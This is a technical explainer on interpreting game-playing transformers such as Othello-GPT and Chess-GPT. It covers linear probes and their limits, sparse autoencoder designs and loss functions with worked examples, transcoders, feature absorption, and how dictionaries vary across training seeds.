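In some games, a test that checks only the next move would be much too easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the game, plays a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

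Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues. The network trained on championship games did poorly on both. For most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, it treated the two openings differently. The network trained on random games did well on both tests. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some moves with other legal moves while the networks were generating games. The random-game network still produced nearly perfect games, but the championship network failed immediately.

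This is a serious objection to inferring a coherent model of the game from legal moves and accurate probes. Cao and colleagues take it to mean that both can be near-perfect in a network that has probably memorised patterns in its training sequences. However, the championship network is an imperfect example. Vafa and colleagues describe the two Othello networks as similar by the older measures, but Li and colleagues had already found that the championship one made more illegal moves and had less accurate probes. It also learned to predict strong players' moves, so it may correctly give a legal but terrible move a very low probability, which the tests would count as a rejection.

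Vafa and colleagues found a clearer case in transformers trained on directions for routes through Manhattan. When the training routes were random walks, a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time, but the compression score was only 0.50. With shortest routes, the figures were 91% and 0.10. The shortest-route model gave valid directions 99% of the time, but only 66% when Vafa and colleagues replaced about one turn in a hundred with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest.

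The championship network had far fewer games to learn from than the network trained on random games, so comparing them does not establish that random games teach the rules and expert games do not. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on samples of both kinds. With 20,000 games of either kind and no earlier training on text, all seven made fewer illegal moves on championship games than on random ones (17.7% and 26.8% for GPT-2). This does not test compression, and championship games may be easier to predict, but it suggests that quantity is part of the explanation. The Manhattan results suggest that variety matters too, because training on slightly perturbed shortest routes gave no better a compression score (0.05) than training on exact ones, even though the perturbed set was about ten times as large.

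Most of the Othello probing studies use the random-game network, which passes these tests. But Chess-GPT was trained on human games, so its accurate board probe does not show whether it treats a position the same way when a different move order leads to it.

An accurate probe does not show that the network uses the direction the probe found. Belinkov points out that the probe and the network are trained separately, so the probe's success is not tied to the network's own task. He cites an experiment in which every example in the network's training data had the same value of some property. The property was useless for the network's task, but a probe could still learn to predict it from the network's activations. To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers have to edit the activations along it and see whether the output changes.

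### When a probe fails

A low score is as hard to interpret as a high one, because the network may encode the property non-linearly, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels, as the black/white probes show. Garg's non-linear probes for black/white reached 89%, well above the non-linear floor of 80%, so the activations evidently contain information about the colours of flipped discs that the linear probe missed.

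Trying a probe with a hidden layer is therefore a sensible check. In some of the networks in *Refit the Probe*, it found nothing that the linear probe had missed (in one case it scored 52.5% and the linear probe 56.0%), which makes it less likely that a linear probe was the wrong tool. But the check is uninformative if the probe is too powerful. Hewitt and Liang observe that if a representation preserves its whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. In Othello, a probe complex enough to replay the game could itself compute the board from a plain copy of the moves.

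Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Belinkov reports one proposal to use the most complex probe available, on the grounds that it gives the best estimate of how much information is present, and another to report accuracy across a range of complexities. Which is better depends on the question. The list of moves already contains the state of D4, so it is not very interesting to learn that a vector contains it in some form. It is more interesting to learn that a single weighted sum can recover it, because the network's next layer can also compute that sum.

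A probe may also score badly because the input doesn't contain the answer. The moves of an Othello game determine the board, but the moves of a chess game only partly indicate the players' ratings. Without an estimate of how accurately anyone could predict ratings from the moves alone, we can't tell whether the errors of Karvonen's probe for player strength come from a limit of Chess-GPT or from too little evidence in the moves.

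Garg gives an example in which the ceiling changes the conclusion. He trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, then tested them on noisier data. The share of variation that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the noisier data contained less recoverable information, not because the representation had deteriorated. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about the same share of the headroom on the noisier data (0.82) as before (0.78).

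### Concepts missing from the list

Belinkov lists as a limitation of probing that researchers must define the properties they probe for. For example, probes for the 64 squares of an Othello board could not reveal whether a network also tracks which empty regions only one player can enter. This problem may be common, since Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that the representations neural networks learn are often misaligned with the natural variables of their subject.

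The neuron study by Singh and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a good list of concepts can leave unexplained. For each of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 of Othello-GPT, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the contents of any square, the latest move, and which discs that move flipped. For 913 neurons, or 45%, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. The others may respond to concepts that nobody has listed, or they may depend on combinations of listed facts too long for the trees, which were limited to four questions in a row. Singh and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining neurons take part in computations spread over larger groups.

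Researchers can also compare networks without board labels. Yuan and Søgaard learned a linear map that aligns one Othello model's final-layer activations with another's, and found that the aligned activations were highly similar. This suggests that different models learn something in common, but a similarity score does not show what it is.

Choosing labels first makes the resulting claim specific enough to be proved wrong and lets researchers calculate how well a simpler explanation would do. Garg recommends specifying the target, the floor and the full input before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several floors if no single one is clearly right. Otherwise researchers could try many labellings and report the one that happens to work best. Nanda and colleagues proposed mine/yours labels only after black/white labels had given poor results, but a lead of 98.6% to 80.8% over disc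 placement is far too large to be explained by luck on a second try.

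## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains on activations alone, while a probe also needs labels. In line with superposition, the method assumes that each activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger set. The goal of training is to recover that set.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of strengths, one per latent, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In the standard design, which Karvonen and colleagues used as their baseline,

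$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d.$$

Each row of $W_e$ reads one latent from the activation, much as a row of a linear probe reads one class. The ReLU makes each latent either off or on with some positive strength. Each column of $W_d$ is one latent's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The approximation $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by their strengths, plus a constant vector $b_d$.

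Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The reconstruction error pushes the SAE to preserve the information in the activation, while the penalty pushes it to keep the total of the strengths low, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Many papers square the reconstruction error. The penalty adds up the strengths instead of counting the active latents because a count changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

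A penalty on total strength leads to few active latents because one latent pointing in the right direction needs less strength than several combined. Suppose the SAE has to rebuild the vector (3, 4). Two latents along the axes need strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ, while a single latent that points at (3, 4) needs a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. A dictionary can't have a separate direction for every activation, so training tends to place directions along patterns that recur often, where they reduce the penalty most across all the data.

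This argument works only if every direction has length one. Otherwise training could halve all the strengths and double the lengths of the directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues therefore fix the length of each column of $W_d$ at one.

Their SAEs took as input the 512-number activations after layer 6 of Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT, and had either 4,096 or 8,192 latents. The larger SAEs had about 8.4 million weights, compared with 98,304 for a full set of Othello probes. Each SAE trained on 300 million tokens, or about 5 million games for Othello, in well under a day on one GPU. More recently, Cao and colleagues took 8 to 16 hours to train SAEs on Othello-GPT and minutes to train each probe.

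### One activation by hand

Take activations of only two numbers and a dictionary of three latents, with directions

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8), \quad d_3 = (-0.6,\ -0.8).$$

Let the encoder rows equal these directions, let $b_d = (1, 1)$, and let every entry of $b_e$ be −0.3. The activation is $x = (-1, 3)$, so $x - b_d = (-2, 2)$.

| Latent | Product with $(-2, 2)$ | After adding $b_e$ | Strength after ReLU |
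|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0 |

Only latent 2 is active. The decoder gives $\hat{x} = 2.5 \times (-0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (-0.5, 3)$, which misses $x$ by 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0.5 + 0.1 \times 2.5 = 0.75$.

If latent 2 had no negative bias, its strength would be 2.8, the error would fall to 0.4, and the loss would be 0.68. Training on this activation alone would therefore raise the bias. Training on other activations may lower it again, because a negative bias keeps the latent off when its reading is small and probably accidental.

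The example also shows why the method needs sparsity. If an activation contained $d_1$ and $d_2$, each with strength 3, the encoder would output only 0.9 for each because the two directions partly cancel. Directions in 512 dimensions can interfere much less than these, but the interference still grows with the number of latents active at once.

### Scoring a dictionary without labels

Researchers commonly report two measures that require no labels. One is L0, the average number of active latents per input. A lower L0 means a sparser description. In the example, L0 for the activation is 1.

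Loss recovered measures how well the network still works when it has to use the reconstruction. The researcher runs the network up to the SAE's layer, replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$, lets the remaining layers finish, and measures the cross-entropy $H_*$ of the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues compare this with the network's normal loss $H_{\text{orig}}$ and with its loss $H_0$ when the activation is all zeros:

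$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Suppose the network's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 6.0 when zeros replace the layer's activations, and is 2.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. The loss recovered is then $(2.2 - 6.0)/(2.0 - 6.0) = 0.95$. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0.

That scale is generous because setting the residual stream to zero wrecks a network, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and got a loss recovered of 98.2%. But when GPT-4 ran on the reconstructions, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of its computing power.

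Even an accurate measure of sparsity and reconstruction would not show that a latent means anything. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could give every possible activation its own latent. Each activation would then use only one latent (an L0 of 1) and be reconstructed perfectly, but the dictionary would be a lookup table with no structure in it.

Dictionaries of ordinary size can fail in a similar way. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They trained four SAE designs with the correct number of latents and L0. When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real data, all four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three found 7% to 9% of the true directions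 and the best found 43%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common. A rare concept in chess, such as an available en passant capture, could be missing from a dictionary for the same reason.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAE's weights at or near random values. These restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for ordinary ones, and scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test of interpretability. Such small gaps cast doubt on both measures, but they don't quite show that trained directions are no better than random ones. In one version, each direction could move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above, so it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the start.

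Karvonen and colleagues could also check their latents against the true board. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good by L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones matched the board better.

### Shrinkage and newer designs

The penalty in the standard loss has a side effect called shrinkage. It falls on the strength of a latent even when that latent ought to be active. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate it with a single latent whose correct strength is 1. With a squared error and $\lambda = 1$, training minimises

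$$(1 - f)^2 + f,$$

which is lowest at $f = 1/2$. The SAE has found the right direction but reports half the right strength. (With an unsquared error and $\lambda$ below 1, this simple case has no shrinkage. It returns as soon as the other latents leave some error behind, as they do in practice.)

Karvonen and colleagues measured shrinkage with a ratio γ. Multiplying the reconstructions by $1/\gamma$ would make them fit best. The ratio was about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, so the Othello reconstructions needed to be about 25% larger. The researchers suggest that the models or the data may account for the difference.

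Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. For each latent, the encoder computes two values along the same direction, with different scales and biases. One value, the gate, turns the latent on or off, and the other sets its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls the strengths down. Because an on/off switch provides no useful gradient, the training loss also includes the error of a reconstruction made from the gate values alone. In tests on language models, Gated SAEs had almost no shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction. Correcting the strengths of a trained standard SAE gave only a small part of this gain, which suggests that gating also leads to better directions.

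TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues propose, have no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. The drawback is that every input gets exactly $k$ latents, whether it is an endgame with five pieces or a crowded middlegame. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead fixes only the average number of latents per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more than others.

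*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold $\theta$ for each latent. Readings below the threshold become zero, and readings above it pass through unchanged. Suppose a latent reads 3 when its concept is present and 0.5 when it is absent. A standard SAE can remove the false alarm by lowering the bias by 0.5, but this also reduces the correct reading to 2.5. A threshold of 1 removes the false alarm and keeps the correct reading at 3. The loss directly penalises the number of active latents. A small change in $\theta$ usually doesn't affect that number, so training uses readings very close to the threshold to estimate how the average loss changes with $\theta$.

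Karvonen and colleagues keep the standard encoder and change the penalty, a method they call p-annealing. They replace the sum of strengths with

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)^p$$

and lower $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. At $p = 1$, one latent with a strength of 4 costs the same as four latents with a strength of 1. At $p = 0.2$, the single latent costs about 1.3 and the four together still cost 4, so the penalty strongly favours using fewer latents. It also depends much less on strength, because doubling the single latent from 4 to 8 raises its cost only to about 1.5. Starting at 0.2 would be simpler, but in early experiments training then tended to get stuck in poor solutions. Instead, $p$ stays at 1 for the first 10,000 of about 37,000 steps and then falls steadily, while $\lambda$ adjusts to keep the overall pressure about the same. The resulting SAEs had about as little shrinkage as Gated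 SAEs, which cost more to train.

All these designs also have to deal with dead latents, which stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed.

Better reconstruction at the same L0 doesn't necessarily make latents easier to understand. A blind comparison by human raters found Gated latents at least comparable to standard ones but did not establish that they were better. *Jumping Ahead* reports similar interpretability for JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presents a later design that gives up a little reconstruction quality to get more useful latents. It trains nested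 dictionaries together, so that a small first group of latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest. As a result, the first group tends to learn general concepts and the others learn details.

### Transcoders imitate a computation

An SAE describes what is in an activation at one point in the network. It doesn't describe how the next layer uses it. In a transformer layer, the attention step is followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the MLP. It has an encoder and a decoder like those of an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it with the loss

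$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x),$$

where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$.

The advantage appears when researchers trace how one latent affects another in a later layer. The direct contribution of latent $i$ to the reading of latent $j$ is

$$z_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot e_j),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes and $e_j$ is the direction that latent $j$ reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the input. If $d_i \cdot e_j$ is 0.5, a strength of 4 always adds 2. Tracing SAE latents through an ordinary MLP gives no such fixed number, because their effect depends on the state of many neurons at that moment.

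Transcoder latents do not seem harder to interpret than SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 of each from a language model without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents.

Recent chess work often uses transcoders. Lin and colleagues gave each layer of Leela a transcoder with 16,384 latents, of which 30 are active on each square. They also added a similar sparse substitute for the attention step. *Chessformer* (2026) applies a transcoder to two neighbouring layers of the chess model Maia-3, with a reconstruction error of 1.6%.

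A transcoder matches the MLP's outputs but may compute them differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders for language models and found that, in late layers, many active latents were close copies of single MLP neurons. The other latents varied more between training runs and had no stable counterpart in the original network. The proportions may differ in chess models, but a latent that disappears when the transcoder is retrained is weak evidence about the network.

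### Naming the latents

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions. To name latent 1,507, for example, a researcher runs the network on many games, collects the positions where that latent is strongest, and looks for something they have in common. The shared feature is a hypothesis about what the latent represents, and it may well be wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues, for example, looked at the positions that activated one chess latent most strongly and described it as a detector for a knight on e2 or e7. The latent was active for a knight on e7 when White was to move and for a knight on e2 when Black was to move, so a better description may be "the opponent's knight is on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank".

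A program can test the two descriptions by replaying new games, computing both properties for every position, and calculating the latent's precision and recall for each property. The most informative positions are ones where the descriptions disagree, such as White to move with a white knight on e2 and no black knight on e7. If the latent is usually off in these positions, the description in terms of the opponent is better.

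A latent needs to be tested on new positions because its strongest examples show only part of its behaviour. It may also respond weakly to many other things, or stay inactive for most cases of the concept it appears to represent. Gao and colleagues describe a language-model latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored well on an automated test because it covered every case where the latent was active, even though it also covered many where the latent was inactive.

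Karvonen and colleagues count a latent as active when its strength exceeds a threshold. They try several thresholds, from zero to 90% of the latent's maximum strength, and use whichever works best. They match latents with board properties on 1,000 games and check the matches on another 1,000, so a match that arose by chance in the first set is unlikely to hold in the second.

Researchers need labels again when they interpret the directions an SAE has learned. To test whether a latent represents a knight on e7, they use the same kind of program that labels positions for a probe, and they can only propose concepts they already know or manage to recognise. The learning itself is still unsupervised, because the labels come after training and cannot influence which directions the SAE learns. A probe trained to find a knight on e7 will return the best direction it can for that property, whereas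 an SAE may have no latent for it.

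## Why dictionary latents can differ from human concepts

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without having a latent for "D4 is mine" or "my knight is on f3". One possible reason is that the sparsity penalty is lower when one latent represents several facts that are often true together. The network may also compute with such combinations, in which case an SAE ought to find them. Or the dictionary may be poor, because it had too little training or its design doesn't suit the activations. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same dictionary. A latent that matches no familiar concept is a discovery about the network only if the network uses what the latent represents.

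### What two discs cost

Suppose a network stores "D4 is mine" and "E4 is mine" along perpendicular unit vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$. When both are true, they contribute $d_1 + d_2$ to the activation. An SAE with one latent per square rebuilds this sum with two strengths of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. An SAE with a single latent for the pair, pointing along $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$, rebuilds the same vector with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower with the combined latent.

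The sparsity penalty for a run of three discs is $3\lambda$ with separate latents and $\sqrt{3}\,\lambda \approx 1.73\lambda$ with one. For a run of $n$ discs, the penalties are $n\lambda$ and $\sqrt{n}\,\lambda$, so using one latent reduces the penalty more for longer runs. The same arithmetic makes an SAE find recurring directions. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) argued early on that it may lead to latents for common combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

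A latent for "D4 and E4 are both mine" doesn't represent positions where only one of them is, so the dictionary needs other latents for the other cases. The dictionary need not be larger as a result. If both squares are full, separate coding takes four latents (mine and yours for each square), with two active at a time. Combined coding also takes four (mine–mine, mine–yours, yours–mine and yours–yours), with only one active at a time. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* studies artificial data of this kind, in which every vector is a sum of features from different sets, and the same comparison of 2 with √2 applies there.

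The size of the dictionary limits how many large combinations of squares can have their own latents. Three occupied squares, each with one of two colours, would need eight latents to represent every arrangement, compared with six to represent each colour on each square separately. Twelve occupied squares have 4,096 arrangements, which would fill one of Karvonen and colleagues' smaller dictionaries. One would therefore expect latents for small groups of squares, or for the few large patterns that occur often.

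Most of the newer SAE designs don't remove this incentive. A penalty that counts active latents is 1 for the combined latent and 2 for the separate ones, an even larger difference than before. In a TopK SAE, using one latent for two squares frees one of the $k$ slots for another latent that can reduce the reconstruction error.

### A full board is not sparse

SAEs rely on the assumption that few concepts are present at once, but every square of a board is in some state at every move. A dictionary with one latent for each state of each square would have 64 latents active all the time. Even if empty squares needed no latent, the average Othello position would need about 34, since about 47% of its squares are empty. An SAE with an L0 of 30 has too few active latents for either scheme. To describe all 64 squares, each active latent would have to cover about two of them, leaving none for legal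 moves or recent flips.

By the argument above, latents for combinations of squares should classify single squares with high precision but low recall. Suppose D4 and E4 are full, and each is mine half the time, independently of the other. A latent for "both are mine" is always right about D4 when it fires, so its precision is 1. It fires in only half of the positions where D4 is mine, so its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67. A latent for a run of three has a recall of 0.25 and an F1 score of 0.4.

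The dictionary still contains the information about D4, because a second latent, for "D4 is mine and E4 is yours", fires in the other half of the cases. Predicting that D4 is mine whenever either latent is active gives perfect precision and recall. So if latents represent combinations, single latents should classify squares poorly, but groups of them should classify squares well. Karvonen and colleagues use two scores that reflect this difference. Coverage uses the best single latent for each property, and board reconstruction pools all the precise ones.

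Testing this prediction can't show why the latents represent combinations, because the result would be the same if the network computed with combinations and the SAE found them correctly.

### Splitting and absorption

Researchers who study language models have named two ways an SAE can divide a concept that people think of as one thing.

Feature splitting happens as dictionaries grow. A small dictionary might have one latent for "my knight is on f3". A larger one might instead have separate latents for "my knight is on f3 and I have castled" and "my knight is on f3 and my king is still on e1". Each is precise, but neither activates for every position with my knight on f3.

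Absorption leaves a general latent in place but stops it from firing in some cases where its concept applies. Suppose a network has one direction for "D4 is occupied" and another for "D4 is mine". Whenever D4 is mine, it is also occupied, so the SAE can reduce its total activation by adding the "occupied" direction to the "mine" latent and keeping the "occupied" latent off. The "occupied" latent then fires only for the opponent's discs. Anyone who looked at its examples would name it "D4 is yours", although the network uses its direction for any disc on D4.

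*A is for Absorption* (2024) attributes absorption to the sparsity penalty and reproduces it in a small simulation. The simulated activations have 50 dimensions and four perpendicular features. One feature is present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but it showed absorption when one of the rare features occurred only with the common one.

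The successful case shows that the penalty doesn't always produce combined latents. In that case, the common feature coincided with any particular rare one only about 1% of the time, and the SAE had no latents to spare for pairs. Combined latents are more likely in board games, because neighbouring discs often have the same colour and a dictionary of 4,096 latents has plenty of room for pairs.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that larger dictionaries eventually recover the separate concepts. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and whose very small vocabulary includes the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word for the absence of a sidewalk. The separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" would work better. They prove that, under certain assumptions, dictionaries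 with suitable sparsity recover more of the true features as they grow, starting with the most common.

Their experiments with two text-embedding models partly support this. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 latents. Some general features split as the dictionary grew, then reappeared when it grew further. This contradicts the common view that larger dictionaries only produce narrower latents.

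However, the argument may not apply to board games. The theorem showing that the true features are the only efficient description assumes that feature strengths vary freely. Then a single latent can't replace two features, because it can't reconstruct both $d_1 + 3d_2$ and $3d_1 + d_2$. But facts about a board, such as whether a disc is mine, are either true or false. If the network represents each fact with the same strength every time, two facts that are true together always contribute $d_1 + d_2$, and one latent is enough for the pair. The theory also can't separate features that always occur together, and no method that uses only activations could.

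### Combinations in the network's own neurons

To predict legal moves, Othello-GPT has to combine facts about different squares. For example, playing on C4 is legal if C4 is empty, D4 holds an opponent's piece and E4 holds one of the player's own. A neuron can compute this "and" by adding up its inputs and firing only if the sum exceeds a threshold. If each true fact contributes 1 and the threshold is 2, the neuron fires only when all three are true.

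*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report, found many neurons of this kind. It counts 1,036 board patterns that make some move legal, with 15 to 18 for each square. For example, a corner has three lines leading away from it, and each can hold one to six enclosed discs, which gives 18 patterns. The researchers treated each neuron as a detector and compared it with groups of patterns that make the same move legal. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons detected such a group with an F1 score above 0.99.

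The neurons in layers 4 to 6 that met this standard covered 75.2% of all the patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% with a cutoff of 0.9 and with neurons that respond to patterns for more than one move included. This is high coverage for individual neurons, and it did not require an SAE.

The report also found rules that the network uses to work out the board. When the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, but it also fires when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct the error. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps because edge and corner moves are more likely to be legal late in the game.

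The researchers concluded that Othello-GPT probably works with a large collection of local rules, a "bag of heuristics", though they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm. The distinction may be less sharp than it sounds, since an ordinary circuit for adding numbers in parallel also looks like a mass of unrelated local checks, as one reader pointed out in the discussion of the report. The researchers also warned that Othello-GPT may be so large for its task that it has room to memorise rules, which would make it a poor guide to language models.

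Switching off the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 reduced the probability of the relevant move by 1.5% on average and left other moves almost unchanged. Switching them off in the last layer increased the relevant move's probability by 15%, so those neurons seem to lower the probability of legal moves. The researchers suggest that this helps the network give all legal moves the same probability, which is the best prediction when the training games are random.

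In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules with the decision trees that described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Each path through a tree is a series of conditions, such as "C4 is empty, D4 is yours and E4 is mine", so a tree can be rewritten as a list of alternative patterns. The trees predicted the neurons' activity better than a sparse linear formula that adds up separate facts about the board, as one would expect if the neurons respond to combinations of conditions.

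Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Replacing the same neurons with their average activity sharply reduced performance, so the trees had captured something the network needs.

Singh and colleagues also ran a finer test of whether the neurons affect only the patterns that their trees describe. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal. They switched off the neurons for one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block.

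| Effect on the probability of the move | Pattern whose neurons are off | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own patterns, but the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has other ways of predicting the same moves. The results were also weaker for the squares next to the centre.

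Each neuron's output is added to the residual stream, so an SAE trained on a later layer should have latents for some of these legal-move patterns. Such a latent would score badly as a detector for D4 but still correctly describe what the network computes. The network also represents individual squares, since linear probes can read them from the same residual stream. A dictionary with latents for legal-move patterns but none for squares would therefore miss part of what the network represents.

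### Dictionaries that don't fit the activations

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that every SAE design assumes something about how concepts are arranged in activation space. A latent in a standard or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat surface, so it can pick out a concept only if a flat surface separates that concept from everything else. In a TopK SAE, whether a latent is active also depends on how strong the others are, so the region where it is active can have a more complicated shape. However, the TopK design assumes that concepts differ in angle and that each needs the same number of latents.

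To test this, Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. The best standard and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never scored above 0.5 for a cluster that no line could separate. In another experiment, with clusters of between 6 and 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of the variance in a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension.

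They also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between an activation and a learned point. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. They do not present it as the best design in general, since it assumes that distance separates concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also contrasts dictionaries that treat concepts as directions with those that treat them as points.

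These experiments are only a partial guide to board games because they use concepts that exclude one another, whereas a board position combines facts about 64 squares. Flat surfaces are also good enough for mine/yours coding, since a linear probe uses one to separate "D4 is mine" from the alternatives with about 99% accuracy. A standard latent with the same weights would do as well, so the encoder's shape doesn't explain why an SAE lacks such a latent.

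Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a general condition for one standard latent to separate a concept perfectly. The set of all weighted averages of activations with the concept must not meet or touch the set of all weighted averages of activations without it. Even when such a latent is possible, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

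Zhang and colleagues also show that several latents together can separate concepts that one cannot. Disc colour is an example. As before, let $m$ be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let $s$ be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when $m = s$. No single latent can detect this, but one latent could fire when $m - s < 1$ and another when $s - m < 1$. Both are active for every black disc and exactly one is active for every white disc, so together they distinguish the colours, although neither would look like a colour detector on its own.

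### Training again with a different seed

If a dictionary recovers the concepts that a network has, training it again should give much the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents across seeds.

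The latents in an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other. They chose the pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of their features on the much smaller model Pythia 160M. When they compared nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

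Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared between SAEs were easier to interpret on average, but many that appeared in only one SAE also had clear explanations. A single training run therefore probably misses interpretable features that another run would find. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

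Overlap between seeds was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Standard and Gated SAEs with a penalty on total activation strength were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller standard SAEs had found more than 90% overlap. The chess and Othello dictionaries of Karvonen and colleagues are small and include standard and Gated designs, so they may well be more stable than the Llama figure suggests.

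Good reconstruction also doesn't show that a dictionary has had enough training to learn repeatable latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with others trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close in reconstruction. But for one design on the language model Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens matched those of the fully trained SAE, and 29% did after 50 million.

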